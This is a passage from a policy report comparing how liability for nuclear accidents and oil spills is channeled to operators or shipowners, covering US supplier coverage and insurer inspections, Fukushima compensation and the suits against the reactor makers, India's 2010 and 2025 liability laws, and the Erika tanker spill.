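The most visible difference is that American victims can sue everyone, and have done so. The suppliers then need lawyers and must hand over documents, and the operator's policy covers their defense. The contractors' group claims that omnibus coverage ends the usual disputes among defendants. That is plausible for disputes about who pays the victims, but the lawyers still cost money. Expenses took about 41 cents of every dollar that insurers spent on Three Mile Island, though some of that would have gone to contesting the medical evidence even if there had been only one defendant.

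The two systems are closer on insurers' total exposure, because one policy with a single limit covers the operator and its suppliers, which mostly avoids stacked policies. Some suppliers still buy their own cover. At the start of 2019 the pool had 166 policies with suppliers and transporters, alongside those for 58 operating power plants. The Act does not require suppliers or transporters to buy these policies, which suggests that many suppliers do not regard the operator's policy as complete protection.

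Under both systems, the public's claims put similarly little pressure on suppliers. If a supplier's carelessness contaminates a town, the operator's insurer pays, and it usually cannot recover the money from the supplier because its own policy covers that company. The treaties at least let operators negotiate a right of recourse. In 1988 Congress considered making the government's contractors repay it for gross negligence or willful misconduct, but rejected the idea and increased civil and criminal penalties instead. Another House attempt to hold contractors accountable failed in 2005.

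American suppliers run one risk that the treaties remove, that of punitive damages, which punish a defendant for outrageous conduct. In 1995 a federal appeals court ruled in the Three Mile Island litigation that victims could seek them so long as the government was not paying. Another court has read the Act differently, and the NRC has asked Congress to settle the question. Until Congress does, a supplier that hides a known defect cannot be sure that the Act protects it from punitive damages.

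The contractors' group says there is no evidence that this protection has made anyone careless, but one of its own examples casts doubt on that. The group lists a 2017 settlement of about $375 million over Rocky Flats, a government plant in Colorado that made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. Neighbors had sued the contractors, Dow and Rockwell, over plutonium on their land, and the government's indemnity covered the settlement. Rockwell had pleaded guilty in 1992 to environmental crimes at the plant. The case shows that an indemnified contractor can be careless for years while taxpayers bear the civil liability. It doesn't prove that the indemnity caused the misconduct, since the government also supervised the site badly and kept much of the work secret.

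### What inspections and ratings did for safety

If lawsuits exert little pressure, insurers might exert some. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering*, the pool's engineers and health physicists (specialists in radiation protection) inspect reactors, evaluate particular problems, and review unusual events and planned changes to plants. The results can affect the premium. The pool compares each reactor's operating history, including its releases, regulatory record and any abnormal events, with that of all the others it insures, and gives a credit or adds a charge.

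Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance weakens the policyholder's reason to take care (moral hazard), but that insurers can offset this by monitoring, pricing by risk or refusing cover. Insurance makes people safer only if the second effect outweighs the first. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company and has his own industry in mind, finds that this is more likely when the law puts liability on one party. He also favors a specialized insurer without competitors. ANI comes close to that description, since an operator that dislikes its inspectors cannot switch insurers because no other pool sells this cover.

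The premiums, however, look too small to change behavior much. The single-reactor premium averages about $1.1 million a year. If a bad engineering record raised it by a fifth, the owner would pay $220,000 more a year, while a large reactor loses something like $1 million in electricity sales for each day it is shut down. The NRC's report also notes that a reactor's size and location usually affect its premium most, and a plant manager can do little about either.

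Refunds weaken the signal further because they depend on the whole industry's claims, so a well-run plant gains only slightly from its own good record. The pool puts about three quarters of each premium in a reserve and, after ten years, returns what it has not needed. In 2018 it returned more than $53 million, about 92% of what it had reserved from the 2008 premiums.

The reactor owners have much more at stake than the insurers. The insurers' pool can lose at most $500 million on an accident at one site, and in 2019 it passed 27% of that risk to a mutual insurer that the utilities own. The retrospective charge could cost the owners about $15 billion in total, so each has a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. In December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experienced staff to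 inspect one another's plants. They were motivated at least as much by fear of new regulation and public opinion as by the charge, because another meltdown could have shut down the whole industry.

American reactors became safer in the decades after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. But within a few years of the accident the NRC tightened its rules, the institute began its inspections and owners took out cleanup insurance, so the liability insurers' contribution cannot be worked out from the overall improvement. ANI had been insuring and rating reactors for two decades before the accident, and its inspections did not catch the weakness in operator training that Davis-Besse had already exposed. The insurers' inspections probably helped somewhat, but most of the improvement probably came from the regulator and the other owners.

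## Fukushima, where one company paid and the reactor makers were immune

Japan's 1961 Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage adopted exclusive liability from the Paris Convention of 1960 rather than following the American law of 1957. Japan left out the convention's liability cap and did not join the convention. The 2011 meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant are the only full-scale test of legal channeling so far.

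### The 1961 Act

The *Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1961; OECD NEA English translation of the text in force at the time of the accident) makes the operator liable without proof of fault unless an exceptional natural disaster or an insurrection caused the damage. Nobody else is liable, and the Act excludes Japan's product liability law by name, so a company that sold a defective reactor owes the victims nothing. The operator can recover only from a third party that caused the damage wilfully, or under a contract that provides for recourse.

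The operator's liability is unlimited, but the compulsory cover is small. It was ¥120 billion per site in 2011 and, according to the World Nuclear Association, half that until 2010. Private insurers provide it for ordinary accidents. For causes that insurers exclude, such as earthquakes and tsunamis, the government indemnifies the operator in return for a fee. If the damage exceeds the cover, the government must give the operator the aid it needs to pay, provided the government considers this necessary for the Act's aims and Japan's parliament approves the money.

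An accident in 1999 had already shown that the insurance could fall far short. Workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura set off an uncontrolled nuclear reaction, and the insurance paid ¥1 billion. The plant's parent company, Sumitomo, paid the other ¥13.5 billion, although the Act made only the operator liable.

### Three ways to claim

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a 45-foot tsunami over the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima plant. The water disabled the generators and cooling pumps, reactor cores melted, and explosions at three units spread radioactive material over the surrounding towns. The government refused to apply the liability exemption for exceptional natural disasters. If it had, TEPCO might have escaped liability, and victims would then have depended on whatever relief the government chose to give.

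Victims could claim from TEPCO directly, ask a public mediation center to settle the claim, or sue TEPCO in court, and they could try these routes one after another. The US First Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Imamura v. General Electric Company* (2020) describes how the system worked. A committee attached to the science ministry published guidelines on which kinds of loss deserved compensation, and TEPCO turned them into standard formulas. Evacuees could claim for a house in proportion to how long they had to stay away. Businesses could claim for lost sales, including sales lost because customers avoided products from the area.

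TEPCO made provisional payments first and began full ones in October 2011, seven months after the accident, according to its report to the committee, *原子力損害賠償のお支払い状況等* (2026). TEPCO had paid about ¥1.33 trillion by late October 2012 (OECD NEA, 2019). That was a fast start for an accident of this size, but only about a ninth of what it has paid to date.

The latest totals come from TEPCO's progress report, *福島復興本社における賠償・環境再生・復興推進等に関する取り組み状況* (2026). By 31 July 2026 the company had received about 3.37 million claims from individuals and 592,000 from businesses and other organizations, counting repeat claims. It had paid ¥11.74 trillion, or roughly $80 billion at mid-2025 exchange rates. Of this, individuals received about ¥4 trillion in full payments. Businesses and other organizations received about ¥7.6 trillion, which includes the cost of decontaminating land.

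In December 2022 the committee raised its compensation guidelines, after courts had awarded evacuees more than the old ones provided. About 1.48 million people became eligible for extra money, and about 1.37 million of them had claimed it by the end of May 2026, according to TEPCO's *中間指針第五次追補等を踏まえた追加賠償の対応状況* (2026). The company still advertises in newspapers and runs temporary advice desks to find the rest, and it has promised not to reject claims only because the legal time limit has passed.

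The mediation center charges no fee, and claimants do not need a lawyer. By the end of April 2026 it had received 32,254 applications on behalf of about 127,500 people, according to its activity report, 原子力損害賠償紛争解決センター (2026). About 79% of all closed cases ended in a settlement, according to its summary for 2025, 原子力損害賠償紛争解決センター (2026). Cases settled in 2025 took an average of 9.1 months from the start of the review to a settlement proposal. Half of the applicants in 2025 were applying for the first time, 14 years after the accident.

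Courts were much slower. In July 2025, a court ordered TEPCO to pay about ¥100 million to a plaintiff who had sued in 2015 (Courts of Japan, *福島被ばく損害賠償請求事件*, 2025). Victims did not have to prove fault, so the delay came from other disputes, such as whether the accident caused a particular loss, how much the loss was worth and whether the state was also liable.

### Where the money came from

TEPCO could not have paid ¥11.7 trillion alone. Its compulsory cover for the site was about 1% of that. The private policy excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the government paid TEPCO ¥188.9 billion under its indemnity agreement. In August 2011 the insurers' pool said it would not renew TEPCO's policy, and the following January the company had to deposit ¥120 billion in cash to meet the legal requirement.

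In August 2011 the Diet passed a rescue law, the *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (Japanese Law Translation, 2011), whose contents list shows separate parts on contributions, financial assistance and government aid. The government gives a public fund special bonds, which the fund cashes as TEPCO needs money for victims. The fund repays the government with annual contributions from TEPCO and other utilities that own reactors. In 2012 the fund also bought a majority of the votes in TEPCO, which put the only company that victims could sue under state control.

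According to a Tokyo High Court judgment published on the Courts of Japan website, TEPCO had paid victims about ¥7.52 trillion by late August 2017 and had received ¥7.37 trillion from the fund. The government had already paid more than the difference of about ¥160 billion under the indemnity agreement, so outside money covered all the compensation for the first six years, although TEPCO owed contributions in return.

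The fund was still making payments in July 2026, and recovering the money will take decades. According to the World Nuclear Association, Japan's Board of Audit reported in 2022 that repayment could take up to 42 years, after TEPCO's annual contributions had fallen from ¥70 billion to ¥40 billion. Taxpayers pay the interest in the meantime. The other utilities passed their contributions on through electricity prices. Since 2020, grid charges have also included part of the cost, so even customers of companies that never owned a reactor pay some of it.

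The reactor makers paid none of this. If a court had found them 10% responsible and ordered them to contribute that share, they would have owed about ¥1.17 trillion, which TEPCO would take 29 years to contribute at ¥40 billion a year. Victims would not have received more, because TEPCO's liability was unlimited and the state stood behind it. Taxpayers and electricity customers would have paid less.

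### The suits against General Electric, Hitachi and Toshiba

General Electric (GE) designed all six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi and built three of them, and Toshiba and Hitachi built the others. In January 2014, 1,415 people, including 38 Fukushima residents, sued the three companies in Tokyo. According to ABC News' *Hundreds Sue Makers of Fukushima Nuclear Plant* (2014), the plaintiffs alleged that the makers had failed to make needed safety improvements to reactors that were about four decades old. They asked for only ¥100 each because their main aim was to challenge the makers' immunity.

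The suit had grown to about 3,800 plaintiffs when the Tokyo District Court rejected it in July 2016. The court disagreed with the plaintiffs' lawyers, who had argued that the law violated constitutional protections. An AFP report in Business Standard, *Fukushima reactor makers not liable*, quotes a 73-year-old plaintiff who said that sparing the makers "could lead to disregard for product quality".

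On appeal, the plaintiffs claimed a constitutional "no nukes right", which included a right to full compensation from whoever had caused an accident. Without it, they said, nobody would investigate the causes properly, damages would not punish the companies responsible, and the makers would have no reason to take care. The High Court replied that no statute or precedent recognized such a right. It added that Japanese tort law does not give victims a right to punish wrongdoers or deter others, so exclusive liability could not have taken that right away.

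The property rights argument was harder to dismiss, because the court accepted that the Act limits victims' property rights by restricting whom they can claim against. But the court would overturn such a law only if its aim was clearly contrary to the public welfare or its method was clearly unnecessary or unreasonable. It found that the Act's two aims, protecting victims and supporting the nuclear industry, were compatible.

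The plaintiffs pointed out that strict liability alone would have protected victims. The court answered that the Act had to be judged as a whole and that it gave victims more than ordinary law would. It listed the operator's strict and unlimited liability, the compulsory cover and the government's aid, which it interpreted as mandatory and without a ceiling. These are good reasons to think that victims were well protected, but the Act could have provided all three and still let them sue Toshiba. The court upheld immunity as part of a generous package and left the legislature to decide whether the package needed it. It also treated the argument about care as a question of policy.

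The court also rejected claims based on equality and access to the courts. It held that nuclear victims were in a different position from other victims and that the plaintiffs had received a ruling on the merits. It refused to consider whether public attitudes to nuclear power had changed since 2011, because any such change came after the accident.

Finally, the plaintiffs tried to bring, as TEPCO's creditors, any claims TEPCO might have against the makers, for instance for breach of contract. Japanese law generally allows this only if the debtor cannot pay its debts, and the court found that TEPCO's assets had exceeded its liabilities in every year since 2010. TEPCO stayed solvent largely because of the rescue fund, so the public support that ensured victims were paid also prevented them from testing whether the makers owed TEPCO anything.

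Other victims sued in the United States. In November 2017, four people and six businesses from Fukushima brought a class action against GE in Massachusetts, where it had its headquarters. They alleged that GE had lowered the natural cliff at the site by more than sixty feet to save money, put emergency generators and seawater pumps in basements near the sea without flood protection, and provided no backup if the generators failed. They also called the design of five of the six reactors "utterly defective", but none of these allegations went to trial.

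The district court dismissed the case in 2019 because Japan was a more suitable place for it, and the First Circuit upheld the decision in April 2020. The plaintiffs argued that Japan was not an alternative because they could not sue GE there. The judges answered that the plaintiffs could still obtain full compensation from TEPCO. They compared this to joint and several liability, under which a victim who is fully compensated by one defendant cannot complain that another paid nothing.

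The comparison works for compensation but not for how the cost is divided, because TEPCO, unlike a defendant that pays under joint and several liability, could not ordinarily recover a share from GE.

US servicemembers who had joined the relief effort also sued TEPCO and GE in California over alleged radiation exposure. In May 2020, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of their suit. According to the American Society of International Law, the court agreed that Japanese law, which protected GE, should govern.

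Japan kept the immunity after the accident. In 2015 it joined the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, under which only the courts of the country where an accident happens can hear claims. The government wanted to attract foreign companies to help dismantle the plant. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum says the suppliers' immunity is meant to make nuclear exports easier.

### The state and TEPCO's directors

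Japanese lower courts disagreed about whether the state was liable for failing to regulate TEPCO. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled for the state in four cases. According to JAIF, the vote was 3–1, and the dispute was about an official 2002 earthquake forecast and whether the government could have prevented the accident by acting on it. Nuclear Engineering International reports that TEPCO alone therefore owed the plaintiffs just over ¥1.4 billion.

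Later courts have followed the Supreme Court. In December 2024 the Osaka High Court overturned a judgment against the state in a suit by evacuees who had moved to Kyoto. Jiji Press' *国の賠償責任認めず 原発避難訴訟、一審判決を変更* (2024) reports that the judges thought TEPCO could have foreseen a tsunami about 15.7 meters high. But the earthquake was far larger than forecast, and they concluded that the defenses a regulator might have ordered would probably not have kept the water out.

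Suing the state as well as TEPCO does not seem to have delayed the last stage of the four Supreme Court cases much. TEPCO's liability became final in March 2022, and the court ruled on the state's liability that June. Suing the state probably did lengthen the trials, because the courts had to examine what officials knew and could have done.

Victims could not sue TEPCO's directors under ordinary negligence law. A court ruled that the Act replaces that law for nuclear damage, according to a summary by the science ministry (MEXT 2026). The court reasoned that people other than the operator could otherwise be liable, and an employee who made a small mistake might have to reimburse the company. TEPCO's shareholders could still sue the directors for the company's own losses. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO ¥13.3 trillion, which is more than the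 company has paid in compensation to date and more than any individual could have paid. The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025, according to AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025). Three months earlier the Supreme Court had cleared two of the executives of criminal responsibility (Citizens' Nuclear Information Center [CNIC], *News Watch*).

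These cases produced a detailed public record of what TEPCO's managers had known about tsunamis. Victims' lawyers used evidence from the criminal trial in their own suits. *原発をめぐる裁判の現状と函館市大間原発差し止め訴訟の課題* (海渡, 2022), a set of slides by a lawyer who has represented opponents of nuclear power, lists seven rulings that found the company at fault. The plaintiffs pursued that finding even though, under strict liability, they didn't need it to be compensated.

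### Fast payment, and no ruling on the design

Victims knew from the first day whom to claim against, and most were paid without a lawyer or a judge. Much of this was due to strict liability, published guidelines, free mediation and the state's willingness to provide the money. The reactor makers' immunity probably helped somewhat, since TEPCO could not hope to shift blame to GE and so had no reason to delay payment while it tried. But even without that immunity, TEPCO would have had little excuse to wait, because it was strictly liable to victims and had the state's money.

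However, no court has decided whether the location of the generators, the cooling systems or the reactor buildings reflected careless design, so the allegations against GE remain unproven. They might have failed in court, because TEPCO had run the plant for about forty years and could have moved the generators or built a higher wall. A lawsuit might also have ended without a ruling, as the one over Three Mile Island did. But the reactor maker in that case had to explain its internal warnings in open court, and the Japanese Act protected the makers of the Fukushima reactors from having to do the same.

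Official inquiries filled part of the gap. An independent commission set up by the Diet held 900 hours of hearings and interviewed 1,167 people. It called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed TEPCO, the regulators and the government. According to the First Circuit's summary, the commission's main findings were about neglected tsunami research, weak preparations for a severe accident, and poor emergency procedures and training. These findings concern how TEPCO ran the plant and how officials supervised it, and do not settle what GE, Toshiba or Hitachi should have done differently. The commission also had no power to order any of those three companies to pay.

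In March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission addressed one weakness in the design. It ordered American plants with the same types of containment as Fukushima's reactors to install more reliable vents for releasing pressure in an emergency. The plants' owners had to pay for the work, whether or not GE had been careless when it designed the originals.

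## India, which let operators claim against suppliers from 2010 to 2025

India kept the victims' simple claim against the operator but did not make suppliers fully immune. Under a 2010 law, an operator that had compensated victims could recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused the accident, even without the contract clause that the nuclear treaties require for such claims.

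### Bhopal and the 2010 bill

In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal and killed thousands of people. The American firm Union Carbide held just over half the shares in the Indian company that owned the plant. American courts sent the victims' suits back to India, and in 1989 the Indian government settled with Union Carbide for $470 million, about a seventh of what it had claimed.

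Indian courts had followed English strict liability, which excuses a defendant if, for example, a natural disaster or a stranger's sabotage caused the harm. After a gas leak at a Delhi factory in 1985, the Indian Supreme Court ruled that a company running a hazardous business is absolutely liable, with no such excuses, and that a larger and richer company should pay more. That doctrine is hard to reconcile with a nuclear law that caps liability and excuses the operator after an exceptional natural disaster.

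The government's first nuclear liability bill followed the treaties. According to Global Issues' *Bhopal Legacy Haunts Nuclear Liability Bill* (2010), it would have protected equipment suppliers from any suit by victims, in India or in the supplier's home country. PRS Legislative Research's *The Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Bill, 2010* gives the operator's cap as Rs 500 crore (5 billion rupees), then about $110 million. Because only the state and its companies could run reactors in India, taxpayers would have compensated the victims of a defective foreign reactor while its seller paid nothing. This was probably the best argument for giving operators recourse against suppliers.

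Left-wing parties objected to the bill, and the Bharatiya Janata Party, then in opposition, wanted terms as generous as those of the American Price-Anderson Act. In June 2010 a court in Bhopal finally convicted seven former managers of the pesticide plant and sentenced them to two years in prison, but they went free on bail. Seminar's *A new paradigm for nuclear liability* credits anger over the verdict and BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico with forcing Parliament to toughen the law. Parliament tripled the cap to Rs 1,500 crore. The bill had let operators recover from suppliers only for wilful acts or gross negligence, and Parliament extended this to defects.

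### Two disputed sections

Section 17 of *The Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act, 2010* (Parliament of India, 2010) includes both grounds for recourse in the treaties, a written contract and an individual's intent to cause damage. Clause (b) adds a third ground, accidents that result from an act of the supplier or its employee, including the supply of "equipment or material with patent or latent defects or sub-standard services". A reasonable inspection would not reveal a latent defect, so a supplier could owe money for a flaw it had missed despite taking reasonable care.

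Suppose a pump with a hidden crack fails at an Indian reactor and the accident does Rs 1,200 crore of damage. Victims apply to a claims commissioner, who is supposed to decide each claim within three months, and the operator pays without anyone having to prove fault. The operator can pursue the pump maker for the Rs 1,200 crore only after paying. Victims don't have to wait for that dispute, and they gain nothing from it because the money goes to the operator.

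Recourse therefore preserves most of the simplicity that channeling brings to claims, but much less of the simplicity it brings to insurance, because every supplier again faces a risk it will want to insure.

The supplier's exposure under section 17 was limited, because the operator could not recover more than it had paid. Section 46 was a greater danger to suppliers. It made the Act "in addition to, and not in derogation of, any other law" and did not exempt the operator from other proceedings. The Act made the operator liable, but its chapter on liability had no clause like the one in the Paris Convention that frees everyone else from liability. A victim could therefore argue that ordinary tort suits against suppliers had survived. Such a suit would have had no cap, and an Indian court might have applied absolute liability and set the damages according to the supplier's wealth.

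In its *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act* (2015), the Ministry of External Affairs denied that victims could sue suppliers in tort. It pointed out that section 46 names only the operator, and that the upper house had voted down two amendments that would have added suppliers. The Centre for Law and Policy Research, an Indian legal institute, called the ministry's claim "particularly disturbing". The votes show that legislators did not want to name suppliers in the section, but not that they meant to abolish claims that already existed in tort law. No court ever settled the question.

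### Rules, clarifications and an insurance pool

The government never amended the Act, but it tried several times to ease suppliers' fears about it. The Department of Atomic Energy's *Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Rules, 2011* (2011) required supply contracts to provide for recourse of at least the operator's maximum liability or the value of the contract, whichever was less. A company that sold a pump for Rs 10 crore could therefore limit its recourse liability to Rs 10 crore, less than 1% of the operator's maximum of Rs 1,500 crore. The maker of a whole reactor would have had to accept the full amount. The rules also let the right of recourse expire when the plant's initial license or the supplier's product liability period ended, whichever was later, typically after five to seven years.

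However, a rule cannot override a statute, and the limits applied to recourse under a contract, whereas clause (b) did not depend on one. In the winter of 2014–15 Indian and American officials met three times with Westinghouse, GE and the state-owned operator, the Nuclear Power Corporation of India (NPCIL), to discuss the problem. The ministry then published its interpretation, in which clause (b) takes effect only through terms that the operator and supplier agree. But section 17 already provided for contractual recourse, so this reading made clause (b) redundant. Courts tend to avoid such readings, and a cautious supplier could hardly have risked its company on one.

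The government also set up an insurance pool of Rs 1,500 crore, about $240 million at the time. The state reinsurer GIC Re and four other public companies contributed Rs 750 crore, and the government provided the rest until insurers could take over its share. The pool sold policies to operators from 2015 and to suppliers from 2018, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *FAQs Version 2.0 on CLND Act 2010*.

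This removed much of the purpose of recourse. If the pump maker had bought a policy, the pool would have paid the operator's claim against it, and the pump maker would have lost only its premium. The department says the premium depends mainly on the contract's value, the period of cover and the number of sub-suppliers, none of which measures how well the company makes pumps.

NPCIL went further for the Indian-designed heavy-water reactors that make up most of the country's fleet. As their designer, it took on the supplier's role itself, so its statutory claim as operator against the supplier became a claim against itself.

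### Who stayed away, and why

Russia's state nuclear company kept building reactors in India despite the law, starting two more at Kudankulam in southern India in 2017 and another two in 2021. Russia had argued that a 2008 intergovernmental agreement protected it, and a state-owned company can take risks that private shareholders would not accept.

Western companies built no reactors in India between 2010 and 2025. GE's chief executive said in 2015 that he would not put the company at risk by investing under India's law. Westinghouse had planned reactors at Mithi Virdi in Gujarat and later at Kovvada in Andhra Pradesh, and France's Areva had signed a framework agreement in 2010 for reactors at Jaitapur, on the west coast. Neither plan had led to a construction contract by the time India reformed its law in 2025.

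The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva's *Strict Liability in Nuclear Power Sector* reports that possible recourse claims apparently discouraged Indian as well as foreign companies from taking contracts. But the government approved ten more Indian-designed reactors in 2017, and NPCIL's decision to act as the supplier greatly reduced its vendors' risk of facing such claims.

*Back in Play*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the liability law the toughest obstacle to nuclear trade with India, and says the insurance pool failed because companies disliked its cost and still felt exposed. Price and financing were also serious obstacles. CSIS puts electricity from new Indian reactors at about Rs 6 per kilowatt-hour, against Rs 3.1 to 3.5 in recent auctions for solar power with storage, and says long construction times make reactors risky to finance.

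Local opposition delayed the projects. Police shot dead a protester near Jaitapur in 2011, a month after the Fukushima accident, and farmers' resistance led the government to move the Westinghouse project from Mithi Virdi to Kovvada. Among the sellers, Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, and the French state had to rescue Areva, whose reactor business went to the utility EDF. India also barred private companies from operating reactors and, according to Energetica India's *India's SHANTI Act*, still prohibited foreign direct investment in atomic energy in December 2025.

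Experience in other countries also weakens the case against India's liability law. Western companies started building few large reactors anywhere between 2010 and 2025, even in countries that gave them full immunity. EDF's main new project in those years was Hinkley Point C in England, which it largely owns. India would probably still have struggled to get the Jaitapur reactors built if it had adopted the treaty rule in 2010.

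The law seems to have been enough on its own to keep GE out, but for Westinghouse and the French it was more likely one of several obstacles. The main evidence is the suppliers' own statements, and they had an interest in complaining because a threat to stay away might win them immunity. Their complaints were still plausible. The Rs 1,500 crore of recourse was modest beside the price of a reactor, but the possibility of uncapped suits under section 46 was a larger risk.

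### The SHANTI Act of December 2025

India repealed the 2010 law through *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act* (Gazette of India, 2025), or SHANTI Act, which the President signed on 20 December 2025. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* gives the date of entry into force as 21 December, when the Gazette published the Act, but under section 1 the government sets that date in a separate notification.

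The Act lets private Indian companies operate reactors and caps an operator's liability at amounts ranging from Rs 100 crore for the smallest reactors to Rs 3,000 crore (roughly a third of a billion dollars) for the largest. Under section 16, the operator has recourse only on the two grounds in the treaties, a written contract that provides for it or an individual's intent to cause damage. The Act drops the earlier law's clause on defective equipment and its section 46.

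The 2010 Act stated that the operator's liability "shall be strict", on the principle of no-fault liability. The new Act leaves those words out, which makes it less clear whether liability is still strict. Norton Rose Fulbright takes the principle to continue, as does *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill* (Toppo, 2025), a summary for PRS Legislative Research. They are probably right, because the operator is liable for damage that a nuclear incident causes, and the list of exceptions does not include having taken care. But an operator's lawyers could argue that Parliament intended the deletion to change the law.

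Other remedies are more doubtful. Sharma, in *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*, concludes that victims can no longer sue operators under other Indian laws. The Act's text mostly supports him, because section 81 bars civil courts from deciding anything that the claims commissioner can decide, and section 87 overrides inconsistent statutes. But section 91 preserves existing principles of law despite the repeal, and absolute liability is a judge-made principle. The Supreme Court announced it in a constitutional petition, a route that an ordinary statute cannot close, so victims could still argue that it applies.

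Suppliers may also be less protected than the commentary suggests. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025), an Indian law firm, describes liability as exclusively channeled to the operator, and CSIS describes supplier liability as "removed". But the chapter on liability still has no clause barring claims against anyone other than the operator. The claims commissioner makes awards against operators, so a victim might argue that section 81 does not cover a suit against a reactor maker. An Indian court would probably reject this argument, given the purpose of the reform, but an explicit clause would have settled the question.

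Supporters of the Act, including Oak and Budhwar (2026) in *SHANTI Act and India's Nuclear Energy Governance Framework*, argue that it brings India into line with the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which India ratified in 2016, and removes an uncertainty that kept suppliers away. Oak and Budhwar also expect private companies to bring capital and finish projects faster. Sharma points out that operators can still negotiate for recourse.

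The main objection is that the caps are far too low. The highest is about 0.4% of what TEPCO has paid over Fukushima. The government must cover the excess, at first up to 300 million Special Drawing Rights (a unit of the International Monetary Fund), which is not much more than the highest cap. Oak and Budhwar also question tying the cap to a reactor's size, because location and population density affect the damage too, and small reactors are likely to be built near cities. Under the 2010 Act, a small power reactor had the same Rs 1,500 crore cap as a large one. Section 16 gives only the operator a right of recourse, so the government has no express right to recover its share from a careless supplier.

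It is still unclear whether the reform will bring suppliers back. Norton Rose Fulbright expects it to encourage them, and CSIS sees openings for American companies, but neither reports a reactor order. The government's 2026–27 budget added customs exemptions for nuclear plant inputs until 2035. A contract for a large reactor takes years to negotiate, and the ban on foreign investment was still in place when the Act passed.

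India's experience provides almost no evidence on another criticism that can be made of the reform, that it removed a reason for suppliers to take care. *Right of Recourse Claims Based on Latent Defects*, by Ram Mohan and Reynaers, reports that no nuclear operator had ever brought a recourse claim against a supplier without a contract to rely on. India had no accident under the 2010 Act that would have prompted one. Nobody can tell whether the threat of a claim made any manufacturer check its parts more carefully, or whether an operator that had spent years courting a supplier would have sued it.

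## Oil tankers and the Erika, where liability was placed on the shipowner

Nuclear law channels liability to a licensed operator, usually a large utility or a state company. The treaties on oil spills from tankers channel it to the ship's registered owner, which may have few assets besides the ship. Governments adopted the first, the International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage, in November 1969, two years after the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, and revised it in 1992. The current texts are in *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), published by IOPC Funds, the organization that runs the related compensation funds.

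### The registered owner, the immune parties and the second fund

The liable party is the owner named in the ship's register, so victims can identify the defendant from a public record. Liability is strict. The owner escapes it only if the damage resulted from war or an exceptional natural disaster, or was caused entirely by someone else's sabotage or a government's failure to maintain lighthouses and other navigational aids. The owner of a ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

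The cap on the owner's liability rises with the ship's size, from 4.51 million Special Drawing Rights (SDR) for a small tanker to 89.77 million for the largest. An owner loses the cap if it personally caused the damage on purpose, or "recklessly and with knowledge that such damage would probably result".

The 1969 text protected only the owner's servants and agents from suit (IOPC Funds, 2020), so victims could still sue a charterer, a company that hires a ship to carry its cargo. The 1992 text added charterers to the protected list, along with the crew, pilots, managers, operators, salvors and anyone else who "performs services for the ship" (IOPC Funds, 2020). Shipbuilders are not on the list, so they lack the immunity that reactor builders have.

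The protection is also weaker than in nuclear law. People on the list lose it if they cause the damage intentionally or through knowing recklessness, the same test that removes the owner's cap, and the owner keeps any right of recourse it has against third parties. The nuclear treaties have no recklessness exception for suppliers and limit recourse much more tightly.

A second treaty, adopted in 1971 and also revised in 1992, created a fund that pays victims when the owner owes nothing, cannot pay or has reached its cap. The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea a year. According to the preamble, companies with an interest in the cargo should share the cost of spills with the shipping industry. The owner's insurance and the fund together now provide up to 203 million SDR per spill, and countries can join a supplementary fund that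 raises the total to 750 million SDR, or roughly $1 billion.

By 2025 these funds had dealt with nearly 160 spills and paid about $1 billion. The levy depends on how much oil a company receives, so a refinery that hires only sound tankers pays the same per tonne as one that hires the cheapest. The levy therefore raises money for victims but gives no one a reason to choose a better ship.

### The Erika

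On 11 December 1999 the Erika, a 24-year-old tanker under the Maltese flag, was carrying about 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil through a storm in the Bay of Biscay when its hull failed. The next day it broke in two and sank. About 19,800 tonnes of oil escaped and polluted about 400 kilometers of the French coast. The French navy rescued the whole crew.

The Erika's registered owner was Tevere Shipping, a Maltese company formed in 1997 and usually described as a one-ship company. A French government paper published by IOPC Funds (2018) identifies the company's owner, who held its shares through Liberian companies. According to France's highest court, the Cour de cassation (2012), a Bahamian company handled the ship's commercial business, and Panship managed its maintenance, certificates and crew. RINA, an Italian classification society (a firm that inspects ships and certifies their condition),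 had certified the ship.

The French company Total had sold the oil to the Italian electricity company ENEL but owned it until delivery. Total had arranged the voyage through subsidiaries and brokers. It also ran its own inspection program, known as vetting, to decide which tankers to use.

Under the treaties, the owner's insurer was liable for €12.8 million, and the insurer and the 1992 fund together would pay at most €184.8 million. Claims might exceed that, so the fund initially paid only half of each claimant's established loss. It raised payments to 100% in April 2003, more than three years after the spill. Total and the French government had helped by agreeing to be paid last.

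According to IOPC Funds' *Sinistres dont les FIPOL ont à connaître* (2013), compensation had reached €129.7 million by October 2012, of which the fund had provided €116.9 million, about 90%. *Erika* (2024), by the liability insurer ITIC, puts the overall damage at around €500 million, so the treaties covered only part of the harm. gCaptain's *More Than a Decade Later, Total Loses Battle Over MV Erika* reports that Total spent €200 million on the cleanup.

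### How the French courts reached Total

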